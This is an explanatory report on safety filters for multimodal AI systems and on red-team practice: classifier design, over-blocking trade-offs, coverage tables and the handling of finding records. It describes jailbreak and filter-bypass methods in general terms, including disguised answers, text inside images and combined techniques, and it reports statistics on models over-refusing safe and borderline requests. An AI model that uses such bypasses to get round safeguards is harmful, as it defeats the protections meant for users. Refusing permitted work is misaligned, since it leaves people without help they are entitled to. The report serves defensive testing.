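Output screening also has gaps. A user who can disguise a request can sometimes get the model to disguise its answer. Some systems answer with pictures, sound or video, which a text filter can't read. And a user who collects harmless pieces in separate conversations may never receive an answer that is harmful by itself.

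Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe another weakness in Anthropic's earlier safeguards, which used one classifier for the request and another for the answer alone. Attackers got the model to write answers that looked harmless unless the reader also had the request. Disguises like this usually make the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions normally, but 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that disguised the material. The researchers took the difference between the two attacks as a warning that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

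The solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then keeps checking the answer together with the request as the model writes. Paid red teamers attacked both systems with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk success if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

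| System | Red-team queries | High-risk successes | Successes per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |

The exchange classifier's rate is about half as high, but with only two successes the difference could easily be chance. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break. The four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older system took an average of 27 hours each to find, while the one such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

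### Screening the model's reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a text filter can read that reasoning too. A model working through a photographed question may restate it in words, which gives the filter the text it didn't get from the photo. But the model may not restate the question, so a company would have to measure how often it does.

A probe reads the numbers that the model computes as it processes and writes text, which are called activations. The simplest type, a linear probe, calculates:

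probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score w · a + b over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token can't make a whole answer look harmful.

Probes are the most direct remedy for a filter that is weaker than the model, because the main model has already interpreted the request and the probe only has to detect the result. Wolf and colleagues found that unusual token splits hid the signal for refusal but not the topic, so a probe trained to detect dangerous topics should hold up better than one trained to predict refusal.

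A probe still has to learn from examples, and one that Park and colleagues trained did no better than guessing on unfamiliar kinds of input. A probe also works only if the main model has used the whole input, and some models barely use the picture. Finally, a probe needs access to the model's activations, and a business that rents a model through a hosted service usually has to rely on the provider for that.

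Cunningham and colleagues combined probes with an exchange classifier in their final system. Red teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on it, and none found a single technique that got answers to all eight weapons questions in as much detail as an unguarded model gives. This is strong evidence that the system works for one group of harm categories, but it doesn't prove that no such technique exists. Expert testers outside the paid programme had found techniques that worked across the questions on an earlier version without probes.

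### Delay and computing costs

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* calls a guard "a tax on every request" because it adds delay and cost without adding a feature that users asked for. An input check can often run while the main model starts its answer, so users may not notice it. An output check may have to hold back text until it passes. Guards that write out their reasoning are slower still, as OmniGuard's developers acknowledge.

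Computing requirements used to be a serious obstacle. Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the first system because it used a larger model to check answers.

Cunningham and colleagues first reduced this with a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks everything, and a larger one checks only what the small one flags. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and p is the share of traffic that goes on to the second, then:

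average cost per exchange = c₁ + p × c₂

Their small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The average cost was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the large classifier on everything. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because a flag only leads to a second check by the large one.

Replacing the small classifier with a probe saved much more compute, because a probe uses activations the model already computes. The final system used less than a fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier. If the exchange classifier needed about one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic's first system, the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. This is a rough estimate, because the systems in the two papers guarded different models.

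These savings are available mainly to companies that run their own models. A company that adds a separate guard with 7 billion parameters pays to run a second model on every request. If its main model is also small, the guard could cost about as much as the model it protects.

### Over-blocking and the choice of threshold

A filter can nearly always catch more harm by blocking more of everything. Palaskar and colleagues measured this trade-off in the refusals of a main model itself, Gemini 1.5, which is now old. They gave it the image-text pairs from *VLSU* with two instructions, one emphasising harmlessness and the other helpfulness.

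| Type of request | Refused when told to be harmless | Refused when told to be helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 34.7% | 4.6% |
| Borderline (the model should answer) | 62.4% | 10.4% |
| Unsafe | 90.8% | 53.9% |

The helpful instruction removed most of the over-blocking, but the model then answered nearly half of the unsafe requests. It got better at separating unsafe requests from borderline ones, as the gap between the two refusal rates grew from about 28 points to 44. But the gap between unsafe and safe requests shrank from 56 points to 49. Which instruction is better depends on how much worse it is to answer a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one.

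Changing the instruction can also increase both kinds of error. When told to be helpful, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, tested in the same way, refused more safe and borderline requests and fewer unsafe ones. A company that changes its instructions to reduce complaints about refusals therefore needs to re-test for both kinds of error.

A guard that gives a score makes the trade-off easier to control. SafeAtlas Guard estimates how likely an input is to belong to each of its five levels, takes the average level μ, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 100:

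risk score = 100 × (μ − 1) / 4

If the guard gives a request a 60% chance of being level 3 and a 40% chance of being level 4, then μ is 3.4 and the score is 60. A company that blocks scores above 50 would stop this request, while one that blocks scores above 70 would allow it. Small differences in the score mean little. When two inputs were less than 5 points apart, human judges agreed with the guard's risk ranking only 34% of the time, compared with 97% when they were at least 50 points apart.

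Anthropic deliberately sets a low blocking threshold for its cybersecurity classifier to leave a safety margin. The company sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses (which also have legitimate purposes), low-risk dual uses, and benign uses. It aims to block the first two. If the threshold were exactly at the edge of the second group, the classifier would let through every dangerous request that it scored slightly too low. The lower threshold leaves room for such errors, but it also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk dual uses and some benign requests.

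Fable 5 had a larger margin than Anthropic's earlier models. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with nearly all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that in independent testing the blocking lowered Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

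In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should block and retrained the classifier. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85%. The company says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and high-risk requests, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Without one, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately and how much from accepting more risk.

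A block inconveniences the user less if they still get some answer. Anthropic usually sends requests that Fable's classifiers block to a less capable model instead of refusing them outright. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the system passed 17.6% of those that the safeguards diverted to Claude Opus 4.8. The overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of the tasks were diverted. The parent with the cleaning products would hardly notice the switch, but a professional biologist would, because they need the stronger model for the questions that get diverted.

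Over-blocking can be rare for most traffic. Anthropic's first classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of ordinary conversations (about 3,800 per million), and the system with probes flagged 0.05% of traffic (about 500 per million). Both systems covered a narrow set of weapons topics, so a filter for a whole safety policy would probably interrupt more conversations.

### Harmless pictures that trigger a guard

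Guards that read pictures can also fail in a way that text-only guards can't. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can prepare pictures that look ordinary to people but make a guard report a violation. The attack succeeded 78% to 84% of the time on four multimodal guards, even though the attacker didn't know what the user would type alongside the picture.

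In this attack, someone who downloads a picture of a dog and asks a chatbot to edit it receives a refusal, perhaps with a warning about violence. No harmful content gets through, but the researchers class this as a denial of service because it stops legitimate customers from using the product. It could also lead to a safety failure later, if a company switches the guard off after too many wrong refusals.

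The attacker in the study had full access to the guard's weights, which anyone can get for an open guard such as Llama Guard 3 Vision. The result is weaker evidence about guards with private weights. But it means a company using an open guard should investigate a sudden rise in blocked pictures before concluding that its users are sending more harmful ones.

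## How does a red team record coverage by category?

To choose among these remedies, a company needs to know which requests its filter misses. A red team can record this in a coverage table, with a row for each harm category and a column for each form of request. The 12 MLCommons categories and six forms (plain text, text in an image, speech or video, encoded text, altered characters and structured formats) make a table of 72 cells.

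### Filling in a cell

The rows should come from the company's own safety policy, and the columns should include every form the product accepts. For each row, the team writes a set of harmful requests and sends them first as plain text, then in each of the other forms. As controls, it also sends harmless requests on the same subject in the same forms.

Here are two cells from an invented table:

| Entry | Fraud, plain text | Fraud, text in an image |
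|---|---|---|
| Harmful probes sent | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful probes the filter blocked | 90 | 0 |
| Harmful answers | 0 | 40 |
| Harmless controls sent | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless controls the filter blocked | 5 | 0 |
| System version | Filter 3.1, model 8 | Filter 3.1, model 8 |
| Date | 2 November 2026 | 3 November 2026 |
| Status | No failure found | Gap found |

The filter's discrimination falls from 85 points to zero. The model refused all 10 typed requests that the filter missed, but only 60 of the 100 pictures. The cell needs the version numbers of both the filter and the model, because a new model could give 5 or 90 harmful answers instead of 40 while the filter stays the same.

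Without the harmless controls, a team could mistake a model's tendency to refuse unusual formats for an ability to recognise harmful requests. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the five larger models tested gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to the original prompts. Those models may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the prompts or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak. Testing harmless requests in the same form would help show which explanation is right.

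Five statuses cover most cells:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Untested | Nobody has sent probes |
| No failure found | The filter did about as well as on plain text, and no probe led to a harmful answer |
| Gap found | The filter did clearly worse than on plain text, even if the model then refused every request |
| Fixed and retested | The company changed something, and new probes no longer show the gap |
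| Not lawful to test | The law forbids making or keeping the probes or the answers |

Some cells fall between these. If the filter does as well as it does on plain text but a few harmful answers still get through, the filter is probably weak in every form. The team should report this weakness against the whole row.

The last status applies mainly to child sexual exploitation. In many countries it is a crime to make or keep sexual images of children, even for a safety test, so the team needs legal advice before it sends anything in that row. It can still infer some results from the other 11 rows. If a text-only filter misses every picture in those rows because it never receives them, it will miss the pictures in this row too.

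### Sorting by mechanism as well as by harm

MLCommons published a method for organising the columns in February 2026. In its earlier tests, it had grouped attacks under loose descriptive labels, so users could not easily tell which kinds of attack a model resisted. Maple and colleagues replaced the labels with classes based on mechanism, meaning how an attack changes the prompt. Their method has three main steps:

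1. Put each prompt in exactly one class, using written rules that should lead two people working separately to the same answer.
2. Choose which attacks to run by tier. A representative first tier supplies the published results, and two further tiers give researchers wider coverage.
3. Test each system on the original prompts for a baseline, then on the altered ones, and compare the results class by class.

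A table sorted only by harm would be less useful. If it showed that 12% of fraud requests succeed, the company couldn't tell whether to add a decoder, extract words from pictures or retrain its guard, because the figure combines requests in every form. The next year's figure might fall to 6% only because the testers used more of the attacks that the system already resists.

Sorting results only by mechanism would lose just as much information. In version 1.0 of the benchmark, attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers most for violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, and a single figure for each kind of attack would not show this.

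The MLCommons classes cover a single text prompt, so a team using them in a coverage table has to add columns for pictures and speech. It can leave out the classes that don't change a request's form.

Assigning each prompt to one class prevents double counting, but it leaves out prompts that combine methods when none dominates. A photograph of encoded text, for example, fits under both images and encodings. Counting it in both columns would overstate coverage, so a separate column for combinations is safer.

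### Uneven coverage in the first MLCommons benchmark

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of the benchmark, which tested text much more thoroughly than text with images.

| | Text | Text with an image |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 12 | 5 |
| Original prompts | 1,200 | 400 |
| Systems tested | 39 | 5 |
| Types of attack | At least 19 | 2 |
| Safe answers to the original prompts | 79.9% | 83.3% |
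| Safe answers under attack | 60.1% | 58.0% |

Four of the five image categories match a text category, and the fifth is "other". Eight text categories, including hate, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, therefore have no image category of their own. A red team would mark those eight cells "untested" in a coverage table.

Safe answers fell by 25 points with images and 20 points without, but the two halves of the benchmark used different systems, prompts and attacks, so the gap doesn't establish that images are the more dangerous channel. The image average also depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose, because there were only two. One succeeded every time against one system and never against another.

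MLCommons planned to narrow the difference in version 1.0. But that version, published in October 2026, tests only text.

### How many probes a cell needs

"No failure found" means little without the number of probes behind it. If harmful answers occur at a true rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate:

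upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Probes with no failures | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if none of the 20 probes in a cell gets a harmful answer, the system could still answer harmfully one time in seven. Running 100 harmful probes and 100 harmless controls in each of the 72 cells takes 14,400 requests. Software can easily send that many, but people would have trouble checking all the answers.

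Finding a large gap takes far fewer probes. If 60% of requests in a cell succeed, all five of a team's probes will fail only about 1% of the time, since 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. A team can send five harmful probes to every cell, 360 in all, to find the worst gaps quickly, then use its remaining probes on cells where even a low failure rate would be serious, such as those for weapons.

The upper bound in each of the 72 cells has up to a 5% chance of being below the true rate, so the team should expect as many as three or four of the bounds to be too low.

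The formula also assumes independent probes, and ten versions of one request tend to pass or fail together. A standard correction for this is:

effective number of probes = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each request and ρ is the correlation between their results. If a team makes 100 probes by rewriting 10 requests 10 times each, and the correlation is 0.5, those probes are equivalent to about 18 independent ones. If the team finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 15% instead of 3%.

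Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark has this problem because it repeatedly transforms just 24 original prompts in each category. Maple and colleagues publish no category results for individual systems, partly because they can't yet give adequate margins of error.

### Averages that hide a gap

Suppose that 2% of fraud requests succeed in five of the forms and 60% succeed as text in an image. The average for the row is:

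(5 × 2% + 60%) / 6 = 11.7%

A manager who sees only "under 12%" might decide that fraud needs a little more work in general, when nearly all the failures come from one form. Adding forms that the filter handles well would lower the average further without making anyone safer. Goel and colleagues found a similar effect in their text results, where a few attacks caused most of the failures and the weaker ones lowered the average.

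The team should therefore report the worst cell beside the average. But the worst of 72 results is often partly due to chance, especially when each cell has few requests, so the team should retest that cell with new requests before reporting its result.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

People can't read every answer in a large test, so teams usually rely on an AI judge. MLCommons reports that the judge in version 0.5 of its benchmark had a "false safe" rate of 17.1% and a "false unsafe" rate of 29.7%. What these rates mean depends on whether they are shares of all answers, of the judge's verdicts, or of the answers that were truly harmful or truly safe.

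The chosen judge passed 17.1% of the truly harmful answers as safe and flagged 29.7% of the truly safe answers as harmful. Results from the other judges MLCommons tried show that the rates must be read this way. On the same 921 test items, one had a false-safe rate of 84.8% and another had a false-unsafe rate of 75.9%. If these were shares of all answers, at least 84.8% of the answers would be harmful and at least 75.9% safe, which is impossible. Reading them as shares of each judge's verdicts leads to a similar contradiction.

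If p is the true rate of harmful answers, the judge will on average flag this share:

flagged = p × (1 − 0.171) + (1 − p) × 0.297 = 0.297 + 0.532p

| True rate of harmful answers | Share the judge flags |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 2% | 31% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 100% | 83% |

The judge would flag 30% of the answers in a perfectly safe cell as failures. In the fraud row, the cells with true failure rates of 2% and 60% would show 31% and 62%, so the failure rate for images would look twice as high as in the other cells instead of thirty times as high. With 20 probes per cell, the judge would flag about six answers in a perfectly safe cell and eight in a cell with a true failure rate of 20%, a difference that could easily be chance.

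A team can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

true rate = (flagged − 0.297) / 0.532

Dividing by 0.532 also makes the margin of error nearly twice as wide, so the team needs about 3.5 times as many probes for the same precision. The correction works only if the error rates apply to the answers in that cell, and in the MLCommons results they did not always apply. The judge flagged 20.1% of answers to the original text prompts, which the formula turns into an impossible true rate of minus 18%, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe answers than the 29.7% the formula assumes. MLCommons had measured the judge's error rates on answers to attack prompts, which may be harder to judge.

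If the judge's error rates hold for attack prompts, the 39.9% of answers it flagged under attack correspond to a true rate of about 19%. We still can't correct the figure for the damage done by the attacks, because nobody has published the judge's error rates on the original prompts.

Each column of a coverage table needs its own check of the judge against human labels. MLCommons now recommends checking judges separately for each family of attacks, because a judge with high overall accuracy can still handle one family badly.

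An automated judge can also make a system look safer than it is by missing successful attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of FAR.AI's July test, in which the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The researchers compared their judge with human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly marked 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These error rates may be slightly too low, because the researchers re-examined only the answers where the judge and the first human label disagreed, so they would not have caught mistakes that both made.

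The judge's miss rate also differed between rows. It missed 33% of successful attacks in biology but 11% in cybersecurity. If 60% of attacks succeeded in each domain, the recorded success rates would be about 40% in biology and 53% in cybersecurity, and a reader might wrongly think the biology safeguards were better.

The difference matters for FAR.AI's main result, the number of "universal" jailbreaks, which must succeed on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. At the average miss rate for biology, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% and fail to qualify. Ten jailbreaks did qualify in biology against an older model, Grok 4.3, so the judge probably misses fewer of the clearest successes. But finding none in biology against Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cybersecurity would be.

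### Sampling when there are too many combinations

A column such as "encoded text" can contain many techniques, and attackers can combine them. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques and calculated that these could form more than 100 million valid combinations. They tested 1,500 of them. Software chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red teamer picked the other 500.

They also saved effort by testing in three stages. They first tried every combination on eight harmful requests in each of five domains. If a combination succeeded on at least half of the requests in a domain, they tried it on 24 new requests from that domain. If it again succeeded on at least half, they tried it on all 72. The first stage took about 240,000 tests across four models, while running every combination on every request would have taken about 2.2 million. Using new requests in the second stage reduced the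 chance that a combination would advance by luck alone.

The random sample estimates how common working combinations are, while the expert sample gives a better idea of what a skilled attacker would find.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (2%) | 231 (46%) |
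| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The random sample alone would have greatly understated the danger from a skilled attacker. But for Grok and Gemini, the weakest domains were largely the same in both samples, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs of model and domain. A red team can therefore use a small random sample to find weak cells, then have its experts test those cells.

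A random sample can rule out common failures but not rare ones. By the earlier formula, no successes in 1,000 random combinations means that at most about 0.3% of all combinations work, but 0.3% of 100 million is still 300,000, and an attacker needs only one. This estimate is rough because FAR.AI spread its sample evenly across the main strategies and its judge missed some successes. The test also excluded attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and these attacks can work better against the strongest safeguards.

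### Reporting coverage beside the attack success rate

An attack success rate doesn't show how many different weaknesses a system has. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) makes this argument about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads. An automated red team can get a high success rate by repeating one trick that works, so the developer learns to stop that trick while every other technique remains untested.

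They cite results from ASPIRE, another automated red-teaming system, in which the search with the higher success rate found fewer distinct weaknesses. A search that kept refining successful attacks had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct weaknesses, while one that kept trying new kinds of attack had a success rate of 40.0% and found 81. Similarly, the defence that lowered the success rate most removed only 12.5% of the distinct weaknesses, while another removed 18.8%.

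Leaving a technique out of a test can only make the worst result look better. If S is the set of cells that a team tested and C is the whole table, then:

lowest block rate in S ≥ lowest block rate in C

The worst result among the tested cells equals the worst across all cells only if the team tested the weakest cell, or one just as weak. A report that gives the worst result should therefore also give the share of cells tested, such as 54 of 72, and list the untested ones.

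Damianakis and Psounis measure coverage as the share of known techniques that succeeded at least once. This is a good way to compare attackers, but a technique that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts counts as much as one that succeeds 600 times. A company deciding what to repair also needs the success rate in each cell.

### Harms that have no row

A complete table can still omit a harm that nobody thought to list. For example, none of the 12 MLCommons categories obviously covers a voice assistant that encourages a lonely user to stop seeing friends, so testers who work through the table row by row may never look for it.

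Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and concluded that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". They also ran 22,500 simulated attacks, changing the instructions while keeping the attacking model and its search method the same. Instructions that explicitly defined the harm led to fewer successful attacks. Coverage tables usually define the harm in each row, so they could have the same effect. But the simulations used AI attackers and counted successes against harms the instructions named, so they don't show whether definitions keep people from discovering new harms.

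Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) give some more direct evidence in *Organization Matters*. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often stayed hidden until after a product's release. The sample is small, and more than half of them had less than a year's experience of red teaming, but the finding fits the objection. A tester can easily check whether a chatbot explains how to commit fraud, but may not recognise advice that is harmful only to someone with an eating disorder.

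These are good reasons not to rely on the table alone, but without the categories, a team couldn't say which known harms it had tested. A red team can keep the categories and reserve part of its time, perhaps a fifth, for testing without them. It can also include people who know the product's more vulnerable users. Complaints and incident reports after release can suggest new rows for the table.

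When the team adds a row, it should leave the old definitions unchanged so that earlier results remain comparable. Maple and colleagues follow the same rule when they add new classes of attack. The new row starts with six untested cells, so a table with 54 of 72 cells tested now has 54 of 78, and coverage falls from 75% to 69%. A company that rewards its red team for high coverage would discourage it from adding rows.

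## How can a gap be written down and reported without preserving the technique?

A coverage table shows where the gaps are, but engineers need more detail to reproduce a failure, fix it and check that the fix worked. A finding record, the written account of one gap, should give them that detail while being of little use to an attacker. Saving the exact requests that got past the filter is the easiest way to help engineers, but those requests would also work for anyone who obtained the file through a break-in, a lost laptop or a misdirected email.

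The danger grows with the number of copies. If k people or organisations hold a record, and each has an independent chance q of leaking it in a given year, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If a record has a 2% chance of leaking through each holder in a year, a record with 12 holders has a 22% chance of leaking in that time. Engineers, managers, auditors and suppliers can add up to a dozen. A company can guard one sealed file far more carefully, so it makes sense to put the technique there and leave it out of the version that circulates.

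To fix a flaw, developers need many details that have nothing to do with the technique. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at the main developers. Developers need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it (such as through a website or inside another company's product) and where they used it, because laws differ by place. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

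### Which details can circulate

| Detail | Handling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category and class of form | Circulate | Engineers know where to look |
| Component that failed | Circulate | It determines the remedy |
| Block rates, with numbers of probes and controls | Circulate | They give the size of the gap |
| Versions, access route and dates | Circulate | Engineers can rebuild the system that failed |
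| Severity, owner and fix status | Circulate | They determine who acts and how soon |
| Whether the gap is already public | Circulate | A public gap needs a faster fix |
| Exact inputs | Seal, and destroy when no longer needed | Anyone can reuse them |
| Settings, combinations and steps | Seal, and destroy when no longer needed | Anyone can follow them |
| Harmful outputs | Destroy after grading, except samples the company must keep | They stay dangerous after the fix |

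Harmful outputs need the strictest handling because working instructions for a weapon remain dangerous however good the filter becomes, whereas an input loses much of its value to an attacker once the filter catches it. After the outputs are graded, the record that circulates needs to include only the number of harmful answers.

Only two of the 12 reporting systems have a field for whether a gap is already public, although the organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that this information was critical for setting priorities.

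A report can usually name the general form of an input safely because each form covers so many techniques. "Encoded text", for example, includes every cipher a user could invent. But "text in an image" describes almost the whole technique. Anyone who reads that a filter blocked none of 100 such pictures can repeat the test with a phone, so removing the pictures from the record hides almost nothing. The sensitive fact in that case is that a particular product has an unfixed gap, and the company should limit the record to the people repairing it until they finish.

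Free-text notes, screenshots and file names can also reveal the technique, since testers want to explain what they did. One check is to give the record to a colleague who knows the product but didn't work on the finding, and ask them to reproduce the bypass within an hour. If they succeed, either the record has too much detail or the gap is too simple to hide and needs an urgent fix.

### A model finding record

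The invented fraud gap from the coverage table could have this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 2026-041 |
| Harm category | Fraud |
| Form | Text in an image |
| System | Filter 3.1, model 8, reached through the mobile app |
| Date found | 3 November 2026 |
| Component that failed | Input filter, which receives typed text but not the words in pictures |
| Harmful probes | Filter blocked 0 of 100; model gave 40 harmful answers |
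| Harmless controls | Filter blocked 0 of 100 |
| Same requests in plain text | Filter blocked 90 of 100 harmful and 5 of 100 harmless |
| Severity | High on the company's own scale: the model often answers, and the method takes no skill |
| Already public? | No known reports |
| Owner | Head of input filtering |
| Fix status | Open; text extraction planned for filter 3.2 |
| Condition for closing | Discrimination of at least 75 points on new pictures |
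| Sealed material | File 041, two named holders, review on 3 February 2027 |

Recording which component failed saves the most work, because the owner then knows to extract the words from pictures or install a guard that reads them, rather than retrain the text filter. The owner can also build a test without the red team's pictures by photographing requests that the filter already blocks as text.

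A gap involving encoded text would need more care, because the engineer who builds the decoder has to know the encoding. That engineer can open the sealed file, while everyone else works from the record.

The closing condition lets the filter score up to 10 points below the 85 it achieved on plain text. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless probes in each form, a 10-point difference could arise by chance even if the filter handled both forms equally well, so a stricter condition would need more probes.

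The record can also include a cryptographic hash of the sealed file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Someone who opens the file later can recalculate the code to confirm that nobody has altered the tests. The code doesn't reveal the contents unless they are short enough to guess.

### Ways to retest

A company can retest with the original probes, with new ones, or with a harmless marker that the filter is set to flag.

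| Method | What a pass proves | What a pass can't prove | What the company has to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed test set | The original probes no longer get past the filter | Reworded versions would fail too | The technique |
| Fresh probes | The filter handles a new sample of that form | The original technique would fail, if it is rare | A way to generate probes and, ideally, the old filter |
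| Harmless marker | The content reaches the filter and the block works | The filter recognises harm | A meaningless phrase |

In a sealed test set, the red team's original probes are encrypted, and software runs them and returns only the counts. Since the probes are the same before and after the repair, any improvement must come from the system. But the filter may now block little beyond those particular requests, and a sealed set can't distinguish such a narrow patch from a proper repair. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because developers patch the versions that circulate widely, so they adapted the underlying mechanisms to new wording.

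To check a repair, the red team writes fresh probes, which are new requests in the same form and harm category, and deletes them after the test. It should run them on the old filter as well as the new one. Suppose the new filter blocks 90 of 100 probes. If the old filter blocks 85 of the same probes, they were easy to block and the result is little evidence that the repair worked. If the old filter blocks none, the improvement came from the repair.

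However, fresh probes may not include the technique that exposed the gap. If that technique makes up 1% of the probes a generator produces, a retest with 100 independent probes has a 37% chance of omitting it and leaving the original fault untested.

Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a reusable template for later tests. A template can produce any number of new probes that use the original technique, so it avoids both weaknesses, but it is also more useful to an attacker than any single prompt. For text in a picture, the template is ordinary software that draws words on a background and needs no protection. For a rare technique that gets answers about weapons, the template belongs in the sealed file, and the company has to accept some risk of a leak to get a better retest.

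Antivirus software already uses a harmless marker, the EICAR test file, a short file that antivirus makers have agreed to detect as though it were a virus. Without handling a real virus, customers can use it to check that their scanner is running. A chatbot company could likewise pick a meaningless phrase, set its filter to block it and send it in every form. If the filter blocks the typed phrase but not the photographed one, the words in the picture aren't reaching it. The rule for the phrase must act on exactly what the guard model receives, or the test checks a different path.

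A marker test needs so few resources that a company can run it every hour. Hourly tests would soon detect an outage in a service like Microsoft's, which lets requests through unfiltered if the filter is down. Markers also allow a partial test of the filter for child sexual exploitation, where the law may forbid real probes. A blocked marker shows that pictures reach the filter for that category, but it doesn't show that the filter would recognise abuse.

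Software can read a neatly printed marker phrase more easily than handwriting in a dim photograph, so the test should include ordinary, imperfect pictures. The phrase should also stay secret, because anyone who knew it could put it on a web page and make the company's AI agents refuse to read the page.

For the fraud gap, the team could start with the marker, which would show within minutes whether the new extraction software is connected, and then send new probes. If filter 3.2 blocked 86 of 100 new harmful pictures and 6 of 100 harmless ones, its discrimination would be 80 points, enough to close the record. The sealed pictures would add little, and the team could destroy them unless it had a legal duty to keep them.

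### What testers keep in practice

Organisations differ widely in how much of a technique they store or publish. MLCommons keeps the attack strings in its jailbreak benchmark secret so that attackers can't use them, and so that developers can't train against them to raise their grades without making their models much safer. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the attacks were a fair test.

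FAR.AI published two abridged transcripts and sent the full ones privately to the affected companies. Timm and colleagues also offer an unredacted version of their report to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers, who must state how they intend to use it. This lets more people check the work but also puts more copies of the full report in circulation.

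*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an automated platform that stores the exact prompt and response in every finding and can export them for safety training. This is convenient for retraining a guard, but a company that works this way has to protect its whole findings database as it would a sealed file and write separate records to circulate.

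FLARE-AI, the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, does not store reports centrally. A reporter fills in a form, downloads the finished report and chooses who should receive it. Only six fields are compulsory, and the longest version of the form has 30. Forms in the 12 existing systems have between 7 and 53 fields. Longer forms give recipients more information but discourage people from reporting, so FLARE-AI shows only the questions that apply to the case.

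The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last is yes, the form directs the reporter to the authorities and doesn't accept the report. Only one of the 12 existing systems in the survey's comparison gave guidance on such material.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central store of flaw reports would attract attackers looking for unfixed gaps. FLARE-AI doesn't create one, but every recipient still stores its own copy. A cautious reporter could send every recipient a version without the technique and give the technique only to the developers who need it to fix the gap. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the tool delivered reports to only a few organisations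 when they released it in July. It is too early to tell whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Sharing among developers

A technique that gets past one company's filter may also get past another's, so other companies often need to know about it too. The largest developers can share such findings privately through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests.

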